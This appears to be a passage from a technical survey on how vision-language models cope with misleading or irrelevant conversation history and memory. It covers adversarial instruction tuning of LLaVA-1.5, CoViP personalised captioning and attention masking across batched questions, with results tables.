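Training can teach a model to answer correctly despite a misleading history, without extra predictions when the model is used. Park and colleagues, who made the EvalDial benchmark, trained LLaVA-1.5 this way with a method called adversarial instruction tuning. They inserted an extra question and answer before some of the questions in ordinary training dialogues about images. The inserted questions were general, unrelated to the image, or written by their search program to cause errors. A vision-language model supplied the answers, some of which were false.

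Normally, this kind of training teaches a model to reproduce every reply in a dialogue. Here, that would include the false replies. Park and colleagues therefore left the inserted replies out of the training loss, the quantity that training reduces:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \in T} \log p(a_t \mid I,\ \text{all earlier text})$$

$T$ contains only the positions of tokens in the original answers. The inserted exchange remains in the earlier text, so the model learns to answer correctly after reading the exchange but doesn't learn to write the exchange itself.

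The exclusion made a large difference on IconQA, a set of questions about diagrams. The version trained with it scored 47.2% with no history and 47.8% after a misleading exchange, while the version trained without it scored 32.8% and 29.8%.

The next table shows the main results before and after the exchanges that the search program created to be misleading. The first three tests measure percent accuracy on visual questions, and the others score captions by their similarity to human-written ones.

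| Test | LLaVA-1.5, no history | LLaVA-1.5, misleading history | Retrained, no history | Retrained, misleading history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OKVQA | 54.8 | 48.4 | 56.8 | 53.0 |
| GQA | 55.8 | 49.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| IconQA | 48.8 | 41.2 | 47.8 | 45.0 |
| NoCaps | 42.1 | 35.8 | 53.3 | 52.9 |
| Flickr-30K | 31.0 | 19.9 | 39.5 | 38.7 |
| WHOOPS | 39.7 | 34.8 | 42.8 | 42.2 |

On average, the retrained model lost 5.4% of its accuracy on visual questions, compared with 13.1% for the original. Its caption scores fell by 1.4%, compared with 21.0%. However, its training data included examples from all of these datasets except WHOOPS. Training on similar captions probably explains much of why scores on NoCaps and Flickr-30K rose even without a history.

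WHOOPS, a set of deliberately strange pictures, is therefore the best test of whether the benefit extends to new material. The original model lost about 12% of its score on WHOOPS, while the retrained model lost 1.4%. The same search program generated the misleading questions for training and testing, so other kinds of misleading history could still cause larger losses.

After four rounds of general questions, however, the retrained model scored 52.6% on GQA, slightly below the original's 53.4%. Inserting more exchanges during training improved the model's answers generally but did not make it more resistant to a misleading history. Park and colleagues found that accuracy rose both with and without such a history, and that the relative loss on GQA stayed at about 19% whether they inserted one exchange per dialogue, two, or as many as possible.

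Producing the training data also takes a lot of computation. The search took about 50 seconds on one high-end processor for each misleading exchange, or 18 seconds with a compressed model.

*Groc-PO* (2026) tries to prevent the first error from spreading. It uses preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two responses, at three stages: identifying objects, relating them to their context, and reasoning from them. It reports that errors spread less in contexts with several rounds. This training addresses mistakes the model makes itself, whereas Park and colleagues' training also prepares the model for mistakes already in the conversation.

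Training a model to resist one misleading source can make it rely too much on another. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) trained a model on 1,834 pairs of answers to questions accompanied by an image of a false passage, with the true answer marked as preferred. The model then followed misleading images less often. When text and images conflicted, the training reduced the model's preference for images in one input order but strengthened its preference for text in the other. In Khayatan and colleagues' experiment, preference training on false presuppositions also made the model reject some true ones. Tests of these methods therefore need to include earlier context that is true as well as earlier context that is false.

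### Remembering only what the picture supports

An assistant that remembers past conversations has to use only some of what it remembers. Suppose a user once uploaded a photograph of a friend and mentioned meeting her in Lisbon. A personalised caption for a new picture can mention Lisbon if the friend appears in it, but doing so would be carryover if the picture shows someone else who looks like her.

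*Contextualized Visual Personalization in Vision-Language Models* tests whether a model can use relevant context without carrying over irrelevant details. Each context contains past photographs and conversations about the people, animals or objects in a new picture, along with others about visually similar subjects that aren't in it. The model writes a caption for the picture, and a second model answers multiple-choice questions about details from the context using only that caption. The caption should let the second model answer questions about the subjects in the picture, but not about the absent ones.

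The researchers used the same test to train Qwen3-VL-8B, in a method called CoViP. The method rewarded the model for each relevant detail in its caption and reduced the reward for each detail about an absent subject. A separate reward trained the model to identify which remembered subjects appeared in the new picture. In the table, "included" is the percentage of questions about subjects in the picture that could be answered correctly from the caption, and "omitted" is the percentage of questions about absent subjects that could not be answered from it.

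| Model | Included, one subject | Omitted, one subject | Included, four subjects | Omitted, four subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 39.0 | 97.5 | 18.6 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with RAP | 20.5 | 99.0 | 7.3 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with CoViP | 77.4 | 94.8 | 59.7 | 92.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.1 | 96.6 | 32.4 | 97.9 |

CoViP raised the use of relevant memories by about 40 points. But captions also answered more of the questions about subjects absent from the picture, which they should have left unanswered. The share answered rose from 2.5% to 5.2% with one subject in the picture, and from 1.9% to 7.2% with four. Some of these errors may come from mistaking one person for another rather than from ignoring the picture, since the researchers chose absent subjects that looked similar.

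The results for RAP, an earlier personalisation method, show why omission alone is a poor measure. A model that never mentions the past would leave out almost everything it should leave out, but it would be useless as a personal assistant. Whether CoViP's trade-off is worthwhile depends on the use. An irrelevant memory in a holiday caption does little harm, but a diagnosis carried over from another patient's earlier scan could be dangerous.

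### Keeping the help from earlier questions

Guo and colleagues asked up to sixteen questions in one prompt and found that earlier questions about the same image can also help. To check whether the questions had to be about the same image, they replaced the earlier questions with unrelated text questions or with questions written for another image. They counted how many wrong answers each arrangement corrected and how many correct answers it made wrong, compared with asking the question alone.

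| Earlier questions | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| About the same image | 22.3% | 14.4% |
| Text only | 15.7% | 15.6% |
| About another image | 13.7% | 28.3% |

Related questions corrected the most mistakes, and they helped even when they concerned other parts of the picture. Questions about another image caused the most new errors. But the prompts containing them also allowed the model to call a question unanswerable, so some of the new errors may have been needless refusals.

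Guo and colleagues' method reduces the damage and keeps many of the corrections. The model reads the image and all the questions together, so later questions can benefit from earlier ones. When it writes an answer, a mask stops it from attending to the text of any other question.

The first question shows why this helps. The model reads it before the others, so they can't affect how it is represented, but they can still affect its answer, which comes after all the questions. Across 14 models, the mask reduced the number of spoiled answers to this question from 127 to 61, out of 1,384. It also reduced corrections from 53 to 24, because the other questions had sometimes helped when the model was answering.

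Over all positions, the 14 models averaged 62.8% when asked each question alone, 60.2% when asked them together and 62.0% with the mask. The mask improved 12 of the models, by up to 4.71 points, and six did at least as well with it as when they answered each question alone. The mask raised the average on web pages from 67.3% to 69.6% but lowered it slightly on tables, mainly because the two smallest Gemma models did much worse.

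The method needs control over the model's attention, so users of closed models can't apply it themselves. It also leaves earlier answers visible to the model because later ones may depend on them, so a false answer can still mislead it.
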